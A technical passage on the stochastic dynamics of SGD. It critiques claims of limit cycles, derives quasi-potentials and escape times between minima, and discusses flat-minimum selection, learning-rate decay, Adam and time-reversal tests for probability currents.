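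Bradley, Gomez-Uribe and Vuyyuru (2021) derive an approximation for several weights in *Shift-Curvature, SGD, and Generalization*, which applies when there is no current. The most likely point is displaced from the minimum of the loss by −T H⁻¹∇·C, where T is half of their temperature, η/B. In the example this gives −0.1, while the exact value is −0.091. They note that the approximation agrees with the 2017 result that the shift is proportional to the temperature.

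A quadratic loss with constant noise is an exception, with no shift. Another is a network that fits every training example exactly, since every single-example gradient then vanishes at the solution and the noise stops. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* compares SGD with a simulation that uses anisotropic Gaussian noise. When the training targets contained no random errors, SGD concentrated entirely on the top singular value of the matrix that generated the targets, while the simulated process stayed spread out. So even a continuous model with anisotropic noise can fail to predict where SGD settles.

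### Anisotropic noise without a current

Chaudhari and Soatto conclude from the difference between Φ and L that a current must exist whenever the noise is anisotropic or varies with the weights. This does not follow, because in the quadratic bowl, noise with C = H changed the potential without producing a current.

Bradley and colleagues challenge the claim directly. They set J = 0 and solve for the potential:

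∇Φ = C⁻¹(∇L + T∇·C).

The right side is a vector field V that depends only on the loss and the noise. A function Φ with gradient V exists exactly when V has no curl, that is, when ∂ᵢVⱼ = ∂ⱼVᵢ for every pair of weights. If this holds, integrating V along any path gives Φ, and the stationary state has detailed balance. The paper then lists cases that satisfy the condition.

In one of them the loss is quadratic and C = H⁻¹, so the noise is weakest in the directions of greatest curvature. Then V = H²w and Φ = ½wᵀH²w, which is half the squared length of the gradient. With H = diag(1, 3), the loss is ½(w₁² + 3w₂²) and the potential is ½(w₁² + 9w₂²). The noise is anisotropic and the potential differs from the loss, but there is no circulation.

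In another example, the noise is equally strong in all directions but grows with the loss, C = L(w)I. Here Φ = (1 + T) log L, so the density is a power of the loss, L^(−1−1/T). This requires the loss to stay above zero, because around an ordinary minimum with zero loss the density would rise too sharply to be normalised.

In their remaining case, the noise is both anisotropic and variable. The loss is a sum of losses, one for each weight, and the noise in each weight is independent of the noise in the others and depends on that weight alone. Each weight then has its own one-dimensional solution, and Φ is their sum. Bradley and colleagues concede that realistic models are unlikely to have such independent weights.

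For constant noise, the derivative of V is C⁻¹H(w), so V has no curl exactly when this matrix is symmetric, which means that C commutes with H(w). Detailed balance therefore requires C and H(w) to commute at every point of the landscape, a much stronger condition than commuting at one minimum.

These examples show that SGD does not have to break detailed balance, but they do not make detailed balance likely in a real network. *Revisiting the Characteristics of Stochastic Gradient Noise and Dynamics* (2021) makes the weaker claim that SGD in general lacks detailed balance and that its steady state, if it has one, is not the Gibbs distribution. To write down their potential, Bradley and colleagues have to assume that V has no curl. They also need to invert C, which is impossible when the network has at least as many weights as training examples. In that case, their explicit potential is for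 a modified SGD, with isotropic noise added to each step and weight decay added to the loss.

Chaudhari and Soatto do not appear to have replied in print to the counterexamples.

### From a current to closed loops

The argument for loops starts from the velocity of the probability flow, which the 2017 paper treats as a force:

j = J/p = −∇L + C∇Φ − T∇·C.

Stationarity requires ∇·(pj) = 0. Chaudhari and Soatto assume something more, namely that ∇·j = 0. To see what this adds, expand the stationarity condition, using ∇p = −p∇Φ/T:

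∇·j = (j·∇Φ)/T.

So the assumption amounts to requiring the flow to run along the contours of Φ everywhere. It always does in a quadratic bowl with constant noise, and it does in the example above, where the kicks along and across the radius are correlated, but it isn't guaranteed to on a general landscape.

The proof takes two steps from this assumption. First, the current j dropped out of dF/dt, so it does not help lower F and acts as a deterministic motion, dw/dt = j(w), added to the dissipative part. Second, j has zero divergence, so this motion preserves volume in weight space, and the paper infers from this that the likely trajectories are closed.

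The inference from zero divergence to closed orbits is reasonable with two weights but fails with more. With two weights, the contours of Φ near a minimum are closed curves, and a flow that follows a closed curve returns to its start unless it stops on the way. A counterexample with four weights consists of two independent copies of the earlier bowl with H = diag(1, 3) and correlated noise, with all the curvatures in the second copy multiplied by √2. The average flow completes a lap in about 13.1 units of time in the first pair of weights and about 9.2 in the second. The ratio of these times is √2, which is irrational, so the two pairs never finish a whole number of laps at the same moment. No path on which both pairs are moving ever closes, even though the flow has zero divergence.

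A weaker statement does hold by Poincaré's recurrence theorem. A flow that preserves a finite total probability eventually brings almost every path back arbitrarily close to its starting point. But with thousands of independent rotations, this may take far longer than any training run.

The phrase "limit cycles" in the title is also a problem. In dynamical systems, a limit cycle is an isolated closed orbit, and the interesting kind attracts nearby paths. Attraction requires the regions around the orbit to shrink. A flow with zero divergence cannot shrink them, so the zero-divergence assumption meant to produce limit cycles rules out attracting ones.

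A more basic problem is that a path that follows j is not a likely trajectory of SGD. From any point w, the average displacement over the next instant is −∇L dt, and j is only one part of that drift. When the noise is weak, the most likely path from a given starting point stays close to ordinary gradient descent, along which the loss keeps falling, so the path cannot return to where it began.

The current j describes the net motion of a population. At each point, it is the average of the velocity with which copies arrived and the velocity with which they leave. In a bowl with isotropic noise, the copies now at w have on average just climbed there with velocity +∇L and will leave with velocity −∇L, so the two cancel. When there is a current, they do not quite cancel, and j is the remainder. A nonzero j can still be nearly invisible in the path of one network, as in the earlier bowl with correlated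 noise.

### The double-well example

To illustrate the loops, Chaudhari and Soatto construct a process with two weights at T = 1. They choose the potential first,

Φ = ¼(w₁² − 1)² + ½w₂²,

which has minima at (1, 0) and (−1, 0) and a saddle between them at the origin. They set C = I and choose a circulating current proportional to

exp(−r⁴/4) (−w₂, w₁).

Multiplying this by λe^Φ gives the force j, where λ sets its strength, and the drift becomes −∇Φ + j. The current has zero divergence, so exp(−Φ) remains stationary however large λ is. For large λ, the paper reports limit cycles around the saddle.

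This is a valid random process with a current, but it isn't SGD. The drift in SGD is −∇L for some loss L, and the gradient of a smooth function has no curl. Here the drift has the curl of j, which at the origin is 2λe^(1/4), or about 2.57λ, so no loss has this drift unless λ = 0. The noise is also isotropic, and by the paper's own result for isotropic noise, SGD on a real loss would have Φ = L and no current. The rotation therefore comes entirely from the drift that the authors put in by hand, so this example cannot show that anisotropic noise makes SGD rotate.

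The example also breaks the paper's own assumption. The divergence of j is

∇·j = λ exp(Φ − r⁴/4) w₁w₂(2 − w₁²),

which is nonzero at almost every point.

Paths of the drift do not close near the saddle at the origin either. To first order, the drift there is (w₁ − aw₂, aw₁ − w₂), where a = λe^(1/4). When a > 1, which means λ is above about 0.78, this linear drift rotates and its orbits are closed ellipses. At the next order, the divergence of the drift is −3w₁² + 2aw₁w₂. Its average over the inside of such an ellipse is negative, so paths close to the origin spiral slowly into it. This does not exclude a closed orbit further out.

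The noise in the example is also strong compared with the barrier. The saddle is only ¼ above the two minima, so at T = 1 the density there is exp(−¼) ≈ 78 per cent of its peak. Even with λ = 0, the weights would visit the saddle nearly as often as the minima.

The quadratic bowl with correlated noise is a simpler, true example of circulation. It has a real loss, a constant C and a current, and it satisfies the zero-divergence assumption.

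### The rank of the noise

The experiments address two parts of the theory. The low rank of C reported earlier, at most 2 per cent of the dimension, comes from one set. Two of the networks had 13,338 and 26,982 weights, so the noise would act in at most about 270 and 540 directions respectively.

The low rank must come from similarities among the gradients themselves. N examples allow at most N − 1 noisy directions, but that limit cannot explain the low rank here, because the standard datasets of digits and small photographs contain at least 50,000 training images, more than either network has weights. The low rank is direct evidence that the noise is very far from isotropic, and this evidence does not depend on any of the disputed theorems.

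Φ may not be finite when most directions have no noise, which creates a difficulty for the 2017 paper. Bradley and colleagues suggest that the paper never solves for Φ in general because of concern about inverting the noise matrix in this case.

The low rank of C also does not prove that there is a current, because C can have noise in 1 per cent of its directions and still commute with the Hessian.

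### Fourier and autocorrelation analysis

The other experiment looks for loops in the path of the weights, using the run of 100,000 epochs (passes through the data) mentioned earlier. Chaudhari and Soatto trained this tiny network with momentum 0.9 and recorded the weights after each epoch. They computed the Fourier spectrum of the changes from one epoch to the next, and the autocorrelation of the weights, which measures how strongly a weight's value is related to its value some time earlier. Uncorrelated changes would have a flat spectrum, but the measured spectrum was not flat, and the correlations lasted for a long time. They took this as evidence that the trajectories had a deterministic, looping component rather than being Brownian motion around a critical point.

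A flat spectrum is the wrong standard of comparison, because the changes in weights confined by a loss do not have one, whether or not there is a current. After noise pushes the weights outward, the next changes tend to be inward, so the changes are correlated. Uncorrelated changes would add up to a random walk whose variance grows without limit, which the confinement rules out.

Long-lasting correlations are not good evidence of loops either. For a single weight with curvature h and learning rate η, the autocorrelation after k steps is about exp(−ηhk). With η = 0.1 and h = 0.0001, it takes 100,000 steps to fall to 37 per cent, even though a single weight cannot circulate. A network has many directions with small curvature, and averaging their slow decays produces long-lasting correlations without any probability current.

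In the continuous model of plain SGD, if there is no current, the autocorrelation of each weight is a sum of decaying exponentials with positive coefficients, so it never drops below zero or oscillates. A clear oscillation would therefore be evidence of a current, provided that the run had settled and momentum was not the cause. Tests that follow two weights together are better, because the autocorrelation of one weight is the same whether time runs forwards or backwards.

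Momentum produces oscillations even when C and H commute, as in the model of Kunin and colleagues. With momentum 0.9, these oscillations are multiplied by about √0.9 at each step, so about half a per cent of their size remains after 100 steps. They could not by themselves explain correlations across many epochs.

A more plausible alternative is that the run had not become stationary. The norm of the gradient was still falling, and a slow drift toward lower loss also produces long correlations. Discarding the first 1,000 epochs doesn't remove a drift that continues through the rest. Kunin and colleagues found that much larger networks similarly failed to settle. They took five convolutional networks already trained on ImageNet photographs and trained them for 10 more epochs. The size of individual steps stayed nearly constant, but the squared distance from the starting weights kept growing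 as a power of the number of steps.

The Fourier and autocorrelation results could come from circulation, slow relaxation along flat directions or continued drift, so they do not favour circulation over the other two explanations.

### What later work has kept

*Unraveling the mysteries of stochastic gradient descent on deep networks*, the abstract of a conference talk on the joint work with Soatto, repeats the claim that the most likely trajectories are closed loops in weight space.

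Later authors have mostly used the more general idea of a potential and a current. Kunin and colleagues credit the 2017 paper with proposing a modified loss and probability currents, but add that it gives no explicit expressions for them. *Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) lists it among the earliest works to compute a stationary distribution for SGD. The first assessment fits the paper's general theorem, which defines Φ through p without finding either. The second fits one of its lemmas, which solves the case of a quadratic loss and constant noise. That case was already in the 2016 paper by Mandt and colleagues. The 2023 paper describes the analytical solution for the general case as still unknown.

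Ignashin and colleagues place the 2017 paper in a line of work that assumes Gaussian noise and a stationary regime, neither of which is certain for a large network. Within those limits, two of its conclusions hold up well. Minibatch noise is strongly anisotropic, and any stationary density generally has a potential other than the training loss. Huang and Deng state the consequence more carefully than the 2017 paper does, writing that because the noise is anisotropic and depends on the weights, the dynamics "need not admit an equilibrium Gibbs description".

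## Finding which minimum SGD favours and how long that takes

A network's loss can have many minima with barriers of higher loss between them. The stationary density gives the share of time SGD spends near each minimum in the long run, but it usually has no formula when there are several weights. At low temperature, the implicit potential Φ approaches a limit called the quasi-potential, V(w), which is easier to find. We can find it by working out how much noise it takes to push the weights from one place to another.

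### The least noise needed to reach a point

Over a short time dt, the continuous model moves the weights by a Gaussian amount with mean −∇L dt and covariance 2TC dt. The probability density of moving at a particular velocity ẇ during that time is therefore proportional to

exp[−(ẇ + ∇L)ᵀC⁻¹(ẇ + ∇L) dt/(4T)].

Multiplying these factors along a whole path gives, roughly, the probability that the weights stay close to it. The result is exp(−S/T), where

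S = ¼ ∫ (ẇ + ∇L)ᵀ C⁻¹ (ẇ + ∇L) dt

is the action of the path. Gradient descent has ẇ = −∇L and so an action of zero, because it needs no help from the noise. Any other path needs the noise to supply the difference between ẇ and −∇L, and this costs less in directions where the noise is strong. If some direction has no noise at all, a path that needs a push in that direction has infinite action.

When T is small, the path with the least action is far more likely than the rest. For a minimum A, let V(w) be the least action over all paths of any duration from A to w. Freidlin and Wentzell developed this theory of rare events for general random processes. Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2019) applied it to SGD in *Quasi-potential as an implicit regularizer for the loss function*. They call V a local quasi-potential, and their values are twice those here because their noise parameter is 2T.

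V satisfies an equation that involves only the loss and the noise. Suppose that the cheapest path arrives at w with velocity v. A moment dt earlier it was at w − v dt, so

V(w) = min over v of [V(w − v dt) + ¼(v + ∇L)ᵀC⁻¹(v + ∇L) dt].

Replacing V(w − v dt) by V(w) − v·∇V dt, cancelling V(w) and dividing by dt leaves

0 = min over v of [−v·∇V + ¼(v + ∇L)ᵀC⁻¹(v + ∇L)].

The minimum is at v = −∇L + 2C∇V. Putting this back gives

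∇VᵀC∇V = ∇L·∇V.

This is a Hamilton–Jacobi equation, also used in classical mechanics. When C = I, V = L is a solution. In the quadratic bowl, substituting V = ½wᵀUw gives HU⁻¹ + U⁻¹H = 2C, the covariance equation from before, so V and Φ are the same function there.

The formula for v describes how the weights move when they climb. With C = I it gives v = +∇L, which is gradient descent run backwards. In general v = ∇L + 2(C∇V − ∇L), where the term in brackets is the velocity of the probability flow at low temperature. If this flow is nonzero, the weights therefore climb by a different route from the one they take down.

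### Why a falling loss does not identify the potential

Take noiseless gradient descent, ẇ = −∇L, and follow both functions along it:

dL/dt = −|∇L|² and dV/dt = −∇V·∇L = −∇VᵀC∇V.

Neither can be positive, so L and V are both Lyapunov functions of gradient descent wherever V is smooth. In the earlier bowl with C = H, L and V have different contours, but both fall all the way to the origin. A falling loss therefore doesn't show that L determines where the weights end up. This hardly matters inside a single basin at low temperature, because L and V have the same minimum there. But when there are two basins, the one with the lower L can have the higher V.

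### A shallow well that beats a deeper one

With one weight, the equation for V reduces to V′ = L′/C on the way up from a minimum, so each small increase in V equals the increase in the loss divided by the noise strength C at that point.

Suppose the loss has two wells separated by a barrier. Well A is 1.0 deep, measured from the barrier, and has noise variance 2 throughout. Well B is only 0.8 deep and has noise variance 1. Dividing each depth by the noise variance gives the depths in V, which are 1.0/2 = 0.5 for A and 0.8/1 = 0.8 for B. Since the wells meet at the barrier, V is 0.3 lower at the bottom of B than at the bottom of A. At T = 0.1, the stationary density is therefore about exp(0.3/0.1) = e³, or 20 times, higher at the bottom of B, although A has the lower loss. If the noise variance were 1 everywhere, the density would instead be about exp(0.2/0.1) = e², or 7 times, higher at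 the bottom of A.

These odds leave out the factors in front of the exponential. The term T log C in the exact one-weight formula doubles the ratio of the two peak densities to about 40 to 1. The weights also spread more widely in the noisier well, A, so if both wells have the same curvature, SGD spends about 28 times as long in B as in A. These factors matter less relative to the exponential as the temperature falls.

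A well's depth in V depends on the noise all the way from the bottom to the barrier, because the integral of L′/C covers that whole range. If the noise is stronger on the slopes than at the bottom, measuring C only where training ended would give the wrong depth.

### What holds for SGD with separate steps

The continuous model tracks SGD over a fixed length of time, and escapes from a deep well take much longer than that. Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues (2024), in *What is the long-run distribution of stochastic gradient descent?*, avoid this gap by analysing the discrete updates directly. They hold the learning rate constant during a run and ask what happens to the stationary distribution when that rate is small. They prove four results:

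- SGD spends all but an exponentially small fraction of its time near critical points of the loss.
- The time near each connected set of critical points is proportional to exp(−E/η), to leading order, where E is an energy that depends on the loss and the noise.
- For every saddle or local maximum, there is some minimum that SGD visits exponentially more often.
- Nearly all the time goes to the set with the lowest energy, which need not contain the lowest loss.

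To find the energy E of a minimum, we choose one move out of every other critical point, so that following the moves always leads to that minimum, and add up the least actions of these moves. E is the smallest total over all such choices. With two wells there is only one choice for each minimum, so in the units of V the energy of B is the least action for leaving A, 0.5, and the energy of A is the least action for leaving B, 0.8. The difference is again 0.3 in favour of B.

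A third well shows why the full calculation is necessary. If a well D lies on the far side of B, with a barrier of 0.6 from B to D and 0.9 from D to B, the energies become 0.8 + 0.9 = 1.7 for A, 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4 for B, and 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1 for D. SGD now favours D, even though A and D could not be compared directly.

SGD favours minima over saddles because the slightest push sends the weights downhill from a saddle, and they need noise to climb back. At low temperature, this rules out Chaudhari and Soatto's suggestion that SGD may settle round a saddle. However, the theorem does not cover their double-well example, which is not SGD.

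If the noise is Gaussian and equally strong everywhere, the energy is proportional to the loss, so SGD favours the lowest minimum. Azizian and colleagues also treat noise whose variance grows in proportion to the loss, which other researchers had measured in deep networks. With one weight and C = cL, the equation V′ = L′/C gives V = (1/c) log L. If c = 1 and the barrier has a loss of 1, a minimum with loss 0.01 has a depth of log 100 ≈ 4.6, and one with loss 0.001 has a depth of 6.9. Cutting the final loss tenfold adds only 2.3 to the depth, but halving c doubles it. In the version with many weights, c is larger where the curvature is larger, so the flatness of a minimum matters more than its loss.

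They ran 1,000 copies of SGD for 20,000 steps on a standard two-weight test function with four minima, and plotted the resulting density against the predicted one. All four minima have a loss of exactly zero, so the plot is better evidence that SGD gathers near minima than that it favours the predicted one when their losses differ.

The theorems require noise in every direction at every point, so they do not cover minibatch noise in any network that has at least as many weights as training examples or that fits every example exactly.

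The theorems also show that the covariance C is not always enough to determine how unlikely a climb is. A climb takes a long series of unusual batches, and how unusual they must be depends on the full distribution of single-example gradients. Suppose the loss rises with slope s and each example's slope is s + 1 or s − 1 with equal probability. At s = 0.1, the Gaussian formula for the negative log-probability of a climb is less than 1 per cent too low. At s = 0.5, the true value per unit of climb is about 1.22 times the Gaussian one. Once s reaches 1, no example's gradient pushes the weight uphill, so SGD can never climb, though the continuous model still gives a finite value. The batch size does not affect these ratios.

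### How long an escape takes

SGD must cross barriers many times before its long-run preference shows. Each attempt to leave a well succeeds with probability of about exp(−depth/T), with depth measured in V, so leaving takes about exp(depth/T) attempts. Hu and colleagues state this precisely for the continuous model: as T goes to zero, T times the logarithm of the mean exit time approaches the lowest value of V on the boundary of the region. The weights also tend to leave where V is lowest on the boundary.

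For the two wells, this gives the following times in units of the relaxation time, the time a displacement takes to fade within a well:

| Temperature | Escape from A | Escape from B | Odds in favour of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | e^2.5 ≈ 12 | e^4 ≈ 55 | 4.5 to 1 |
| 0.1 | e^5 ≈ 150 | e^8 ≈ 3,000 | 20 to 1 |
| 0.05 | e^10 ≈ 22,000 | e^16 ≈ 9 million | 400 to 1 |
| 0.01 | e^50 ≈ 5 × 10²¹ | e^80 ≈ 6 × 10³⁴ | 10¹³ to 1 |

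Lowering the temperature makes the preference for B overwhelming, but it also makes the move from A to B too slow to observe. A run that starts in A at T = 0.01 will still be in A when it stops, so it never reaches the distribution described by the odds in the last column.

At T = 0.1, the starting point stops mattering after about e⁵ relaxation times, not e⁸, because a copy that starts in A takes about e⁵ relaxation times to leave, while a copy that starts in B is already where most copies will end up.

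In the earlier one-weight example, T was about 0.0016, so leaving a well of depth 0.5 would take e³²⁰ relaxation times. A million steps contain 100,000 relaxation times if each lasts 10 steps. Since log 100,000 is 11.5, such a run can cross only barriers lower than about 11.5T, or 0.018 in V. Factors in front of the exponential shift this limit somewhat, but it grows only with the logarithm of the run length, so a run ten times as long raises it only to 13.8T.

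The shape of the noise affects escape as well as its strength. Hu and colleagues take the round bowl L = w₁² + w₂² and ask how long the weights stay within distance 1 of the bottom. They give the two weights noise of variance μ and 2 − μ, so that the total is always 2. The equation for V has the solution

V = w₁²/μ + w₂²/(2 − μ).

With equal noise, V is 1 everywhere on the boundary, and the exit time grows like exp(1/T). With μ close to 2, V falls to about ½ at the two points where the noisy axis meets the boundary, and the exit time grows like exp(1/(2T)). At T = 0.05, the exponents are 20 and 10. In simulated runs of 140,000 steps, the weights left the region when the noise was unequal, mainly along the noisy axis, but stayed inside when it was equal.

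They then put two such bowls with the same minimum loss side by side, and gave one strongly unequal noise and the other nearly equal noise. At T = 0.1, a run of 22,000 steps that started in the bowl with unequal noise moved to the other one, and a run that started in the other one stayed there. One pair of runs shows that this can happen but doesn't measure how likely it is. The loss is also flat everywhere outside the bowls, so the weights could drift away indefinitely and no stationary distribution exists. Adding a steep rise in the loss far from the bowls would fix this without changing what the example illustrates.

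### The time to reach the lowest loss

A practitioner may care more about how soon SGD first finds the lowest loss than about where it spends its time. *The global convergence time of stochastic gradient descent in non-convex landscapes* (Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues, 2025) proves upper and lower bounds on this time for discrete SGD. Both have the form exp(E/η), and for small enough η the exponents agree as closely as desired. E depends on the starting point, the loss and the noise.

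The exponent comes from the worst trap that the weights might fall into on the way, even if it lies in the wrong direction. The paper's example is a two-weight loss with three minima in a row. The global minimum is at one end, the run starts in the middle one, and a second local minimum at the far end is deeper than the middle one. With Gaussian noise of variance σ² in each direction, the mean time grows like

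exp[2(L_barrier − L_far)/(ησ²)],

where L_barrier is the loss at the saddle between the middle and global minima, and L_far is the loss at the far minimum. The height of the other saddle, between the middle and far minima, does not appear. If that saddle is the higher of the two, raising it makes the wrong turn less likely, but it makes the stay in the far minimum longer by the same factor. The two effects cancel in the mean.

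The experiment used 500 runs at each of several learning rates. The logarithm of the convergence time followed a straight line when plotted against 1/η. The best-fitting line had an R² of 0.99, where 1 is a perfect fit, and a line with the slope fixed by the theory had an R² of 0.97. The times also fell into two groups, roughly matching the runs that went straight to the global minimum and those that visited the far minimum first. The mean convergence time is therefore a poor guide to a typical run, since most runs could finish quickly while a few very slow ones largely determine the mean.

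If every local minimum of the loss is global, E is zero and the time grows more slowly than exponentially in 1/η. Azizian and colleagues cite results showing that networks have this kind of landscape when a hidden layer is at least as wide as the number of training examples. Other results show that once the layers have about √N units, any false minima are very shallow. The exponential barrier largely disappears for such networks, but some of them fit the data exactly, so the noise vanishes at the solution, a case the paper leaves to future work.

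SGD can reach the point of lowest loss and then leave it. In the two-well example at T = 0.1, a run that starts in B takes about e⁸ relaxation times to reach the bottom of A and leaves after about another e⁵.

### When the weights stop moving between valleys

So far the landscape has been fixed, but during a real run the weights move into regions with different curvature, noise and barriers. *Noise-Driven Exploration and Transient Freezing Select Flat Minima in Stochastic Gradient Descent* examines how this affects which minimum SGD selects.

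The researchers trained a small network on images of handwritten digits, with a learning rate of 0.05 and batches of 50. At various points in the run, they copied the weights and continued training the copy with full-batch gradient descent, which has no noise and so takes the copy to the minimum of the valley it is already in. They measured flatness as the inverse of the geometric mean of the ten largest curvatures. Copies from later in the run reached flatter minima with a lower test loss.

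To find when a run commits to a valley, the researchers compared which test images the endpoints misclassified. Copies made early in training led to networks that made different mistakes. Copies made after a certain point, which the researchers call the freezing time, all led to networks that made nearly the same mistakes. In most settings, the freezing time came no later than when the network first classified every training image correctly.

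They repeated the experiment with learning rates from 0.002 to 0.1 and batch sizes from 10 to 500. For each setting, they did 20 runs from the same starting weights. The freezing time, measured as steps times learning rate, increased with the ratio of learning rate to batch size, η/B. Noisier runs also ended further apart and in flatter regions on average.

The evidence is good that noise delays a run's commitment to one valley on this task, but weaker on what happens before then. Two copies made early in a run can reach different valleys either because the run crossed a barrier or because it had not yet entered any valley. The benefit for test accuracy was small. Average accuracy hardly varied between settings, and the reported improvement is in the best of 20 runs, which can rise just because the runs are more varied.

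A model built to explain the results has two weights. One weight, y, moves slowly and represents progress in training. The other, x, can sit in either of two equally deep valleys, one flatter than the other by a factor γ. As y grows, the valleys become flatter and the barrier between them rises. The noise covariance is proportional to the Hessian, so the flatter valley has weaker noise.

In the two-well example with equal losses, dividing each valley's depth by its noise makes the flatter valley γ times as deep in V as the sharper one. The effective loss mentioned earlier uses a single shared temperature, the geometric mean of the temperatures in the two valleys, so it makes the flatter valley deeper by a factor of √γ and the sharper one shallower by the same factor.

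The model's prefactors are less reliable than its exponentials. For isotropic noise, the paper gives odds of γ to 1 in favour of the flatter valley, but integrating the Gibbs density over each valley gives √γ to 1. The paper's probability current also omits the term caused by the change in noise at the ridge. After both errors are corrected, noise that follows the Hessian still favours the flatter valley more than isotropic noise does.

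Stronger noise led to flatter minima in the network experiments, even though at any fixed y it weakens the preference for the flatter valley, just as the odds in the table shrink when the temperature rises. The model accounts for both results through the time at which the odds freeze. Early on, the barrier is low and the weights cross it often enough to keep the odds at their quasi-steady value. As the barrier grows, crossings become too rare for the odds to keep adjusting, and the odds freeze at whatever value they have then. Stronger noise delays this freezing to a later stage, when the difference in depth between the valleys is larger.

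In the model's approximation, the final odds for the flatter valley grow in proportion to the noise strength raised to the power (γ − 1)/2. For γ = 2, doubling the noise multiplies the odds by about 1.4. The researchers also simulated the discrete updates, with 2,000 runs per setting, half starting on each side. The share of runs that ended in the flatter valley rose with both the learning rate and the noise, as predicted.

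The model assumes a rising barrier and flattening valleys, so it cannot show that real landscapes have them. It does show that the valley where a run ends can depend on noise in the opposite way from the stationary distribution. In that case, the lowest point of V does not predict where the run ends.

### Learning-rate decay

Training schedules usually lower the learning rate during training, which also lowers the temperature. Azizian and colleagues point out that when the learning rate goes to zero at a suitable pace, SGD settles permanently near one set of critical points. The set depends on the starting weights and on chance events early in training. They know of no result that gives the probability of settling near each set.

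The temperature would have to fall very slowly for the starting point not to matter. Suppose the temperature at time t is T = c/log t. The rate of escape from a well of depth D is then about exp(−D/T) = t^(−D/c). If c is smaller than D, the integral of this rate over all future time is finite, and the weights may never leave. The weights are therefore sure to leave well A, which has a depth of 0.5, only if the temperature falls no faster than 0.5/log t. At that rate, it would not reach 0.01 until t = e⁵⁰.

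Ordinary schedules cool much faster, so the odds stop changing before the cooling ends. Suppose SGD has reached its stationary distribution over A and B at T = 0.1, and the temperature then falls over about 10,000 relaxation times. Escapes from A stop roughly when each would take as long as the cooling, which is at T ≈ 0.054. The odds for B then stay at about 250 to 1, although the stationary odds at T = 0.01 would be 10¹³ to 1. If the cooling is ten times as fast, the odds stay at about 60 to 1.

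Within a single well, the mean excess loss is proportional to the temperature, so a tenfold cut in the learning rate η removes nine-tenths of that excess if the weights have time to adjust. They adjust quickly along sharply curved directions but slowly along flat ones, and the flat directions become slower still as η falls. The flattest directions therefore keep the spread they had at a higher temperature, so no single temperature describes all the weights after the learning rate decays.

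These calculations are consistent with the conclusion in *Noise-Driven Exploration and Transient Freezing* that a learning-rate or batch-size schedule also controls when the run settles into one basin.

### A single pass through the data

Language models are often pretrained on most of their text only once, so each batch is a fresh sample. Its gradient then averages to the gradient of the expected loss on new text, rather than of the average loss over a fixed training set. The formulas still apply if we use the expected loss for L and the covariance of gradients across all such text for C. The noise is no longer limited to N − 1 directions, because the supply of possible examples is practically endless.

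Training for a single pass over the data limits how long SGD runs. A trillion tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads) in batches of four million make 250,000 steps. If the relaxation time is 10 steps, that is 25,000 relaxation times, enough to cross barriers of up to about 10T. In directions where η times the curvature is below about 2 × 10⁻⁶, SGD will not have reached its stationary spread even within one basin. The learning rate also usually changes during the pass. A stationary distribution for such a model therefore describes what would happen if training continued indefinitely on new text at a fixed learning rate. It may still describe the sharply curved directions fairly well while the learning rate changes little.

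### Adam and AdamW

Language models usually train with Adam or its variant AdamW instead of plain SGD. Adam divides the step in each weight by a running estimate of how large that weight's gradients have recently been. If these estimates change slowly, we can collect their inverses in a diagonal matrix P. The drift becomes −P∇L, the noise covariance becomes PCP, and the equation for V becomes

∇VᵀPCP∇V = ∇VᵀP∇L.

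With one weight this gives V′ = L′/(PC). Near a minimum the noise makes up most of the gradient, so P is roughly proportional to 1/√C and V′ is proportional to L′/√C. Adam therefore replaces the noise variance in V′ with the standard deviation. In the two-well example the depths become 1.0/√2 ≈ 0.71 and 0.8. If the learning rate is chosen to keep the temperature at 0.1, B is still favoured, but only by about 2.5 to 1 instead of 20 to 1. This calculation ignores momentum and the delay in the running estimates, and the theorems of Azizian and colleagues do not cover Adam.

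AdamW adds weight decay outside the division, so the drift is −P∇L − λw. This drift vanishes where ∇L = −λP⁻¹w, so weights with noisier gradients are pulled more strongly toward zero. Gradient noise therefore changes where the drift vanishes, even if we ignore the random motion it causes.

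## Testing whether SGD keeps moving in loops

Near a minimum, the theory predicts a probability current whenever the Hessian H and the noise covariance C do not commute. To detect this current in a run, we need a quantity that changes when we reverse the order of the recorded weights. Under detailed balance, any stretch of a stationary run is exactly as likely as its reverse, so the quantity's forward and backward averages must agree. If the averages differ once the run has settled, the weights are circulating.

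### Three quantities that depend on the direction of time

The simplest test compares two weights at different times. It uses Gᵢⱼ(τ), the average of wᵢ(t + τ) wⱼ(t), where wᵢ is weight i's deviation from its long-run mean. This is the covariance of weight i with weight j a time τ earlier. Playing the run backwards turns Gᵢⱼ into Gⱼᵢ, so detailed balance requires Gᵢⱼ(τ) = Gⱼᵢ(τ) for every pair of weights and every lag τ.

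A second test adds up the area that the path sweeps out around the minimum. At each step, add

½(w₁Δw₂ − w₂Δw₁),

where Δ means the change in that step. This is the area of the triangle between the minimum and the two ends of the step, counted as positive for an anticlockwise step and negative for a clockwise one. Without a current the total wanders around zero, and with one it grows in proportion to time. The growth has to be steady, because a run that is still settling also sweeps area. If the noise is switched off and the weights relax from (a, a) in the bowl with H = diag(1, 3), their path bends and sweeps an area of −a²/4, but only once.

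The third quantity is entropy production, the average logarithm of how much more likely a stretch of the run is than its reverse. Adhikari, Kabakçıoğlu and colleagues (2023), in *Machine learning in and out of equilibrium*, compute it for SGD from the velocity of the probability flow, v = J/p. Each step contributes

σ = vᵀ(TC)⁻¹Δw,

which is positive when the step goes with the flow and negative when it goes against it. The average per unit of time is the mean of vᵀ(TC)⁻¹v, which is zero only if v is zero wherever the weights go. Unlike the first two quantities, it requires C to have an inverse.

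### The three tests on a bowl with correlated noise

The earlier example, with H = diag(1, 3) and C = (1, 0.5; 0.5, 1), has a current, and we can compute all three quantities by hand. Its stationary covariance is S = T (1, 1/4; 1/4, 1/3).

After a time τ the pull has shrunk wᵢ by a factor exp(−hᵢτ) on average, so Gᵢⱼ(τ) = exp(−hᵢτ)Sᵢⱼ. This gives

G₁₂ = (T/4) e^(−τ) and G₂₁ = (T/4) e^(−3τ).

The two agree at τ = 0 and differ most at τ = ½ log 3 ≈ 0.55. At that lag, dividing by the standard deviations gives a correlation of 1/4 between w₁ and the earlier w₂, and 1/12 between w₂ and the earlier w₁. Because w₁ returns to zero more slowly, an old value of w₂ predicts the present w₁ better than an old value of w₁ predicts the present w₂.

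The noise averages out of the area, and the pull changes w₁ and w₂ at the rates −w₁ and −3w₂. The area therefore changes at a mean rate of ½(−3 + 1)S₁₂ = −T/4 per unit of time. The minus sign means that the motion is clockwise on average.

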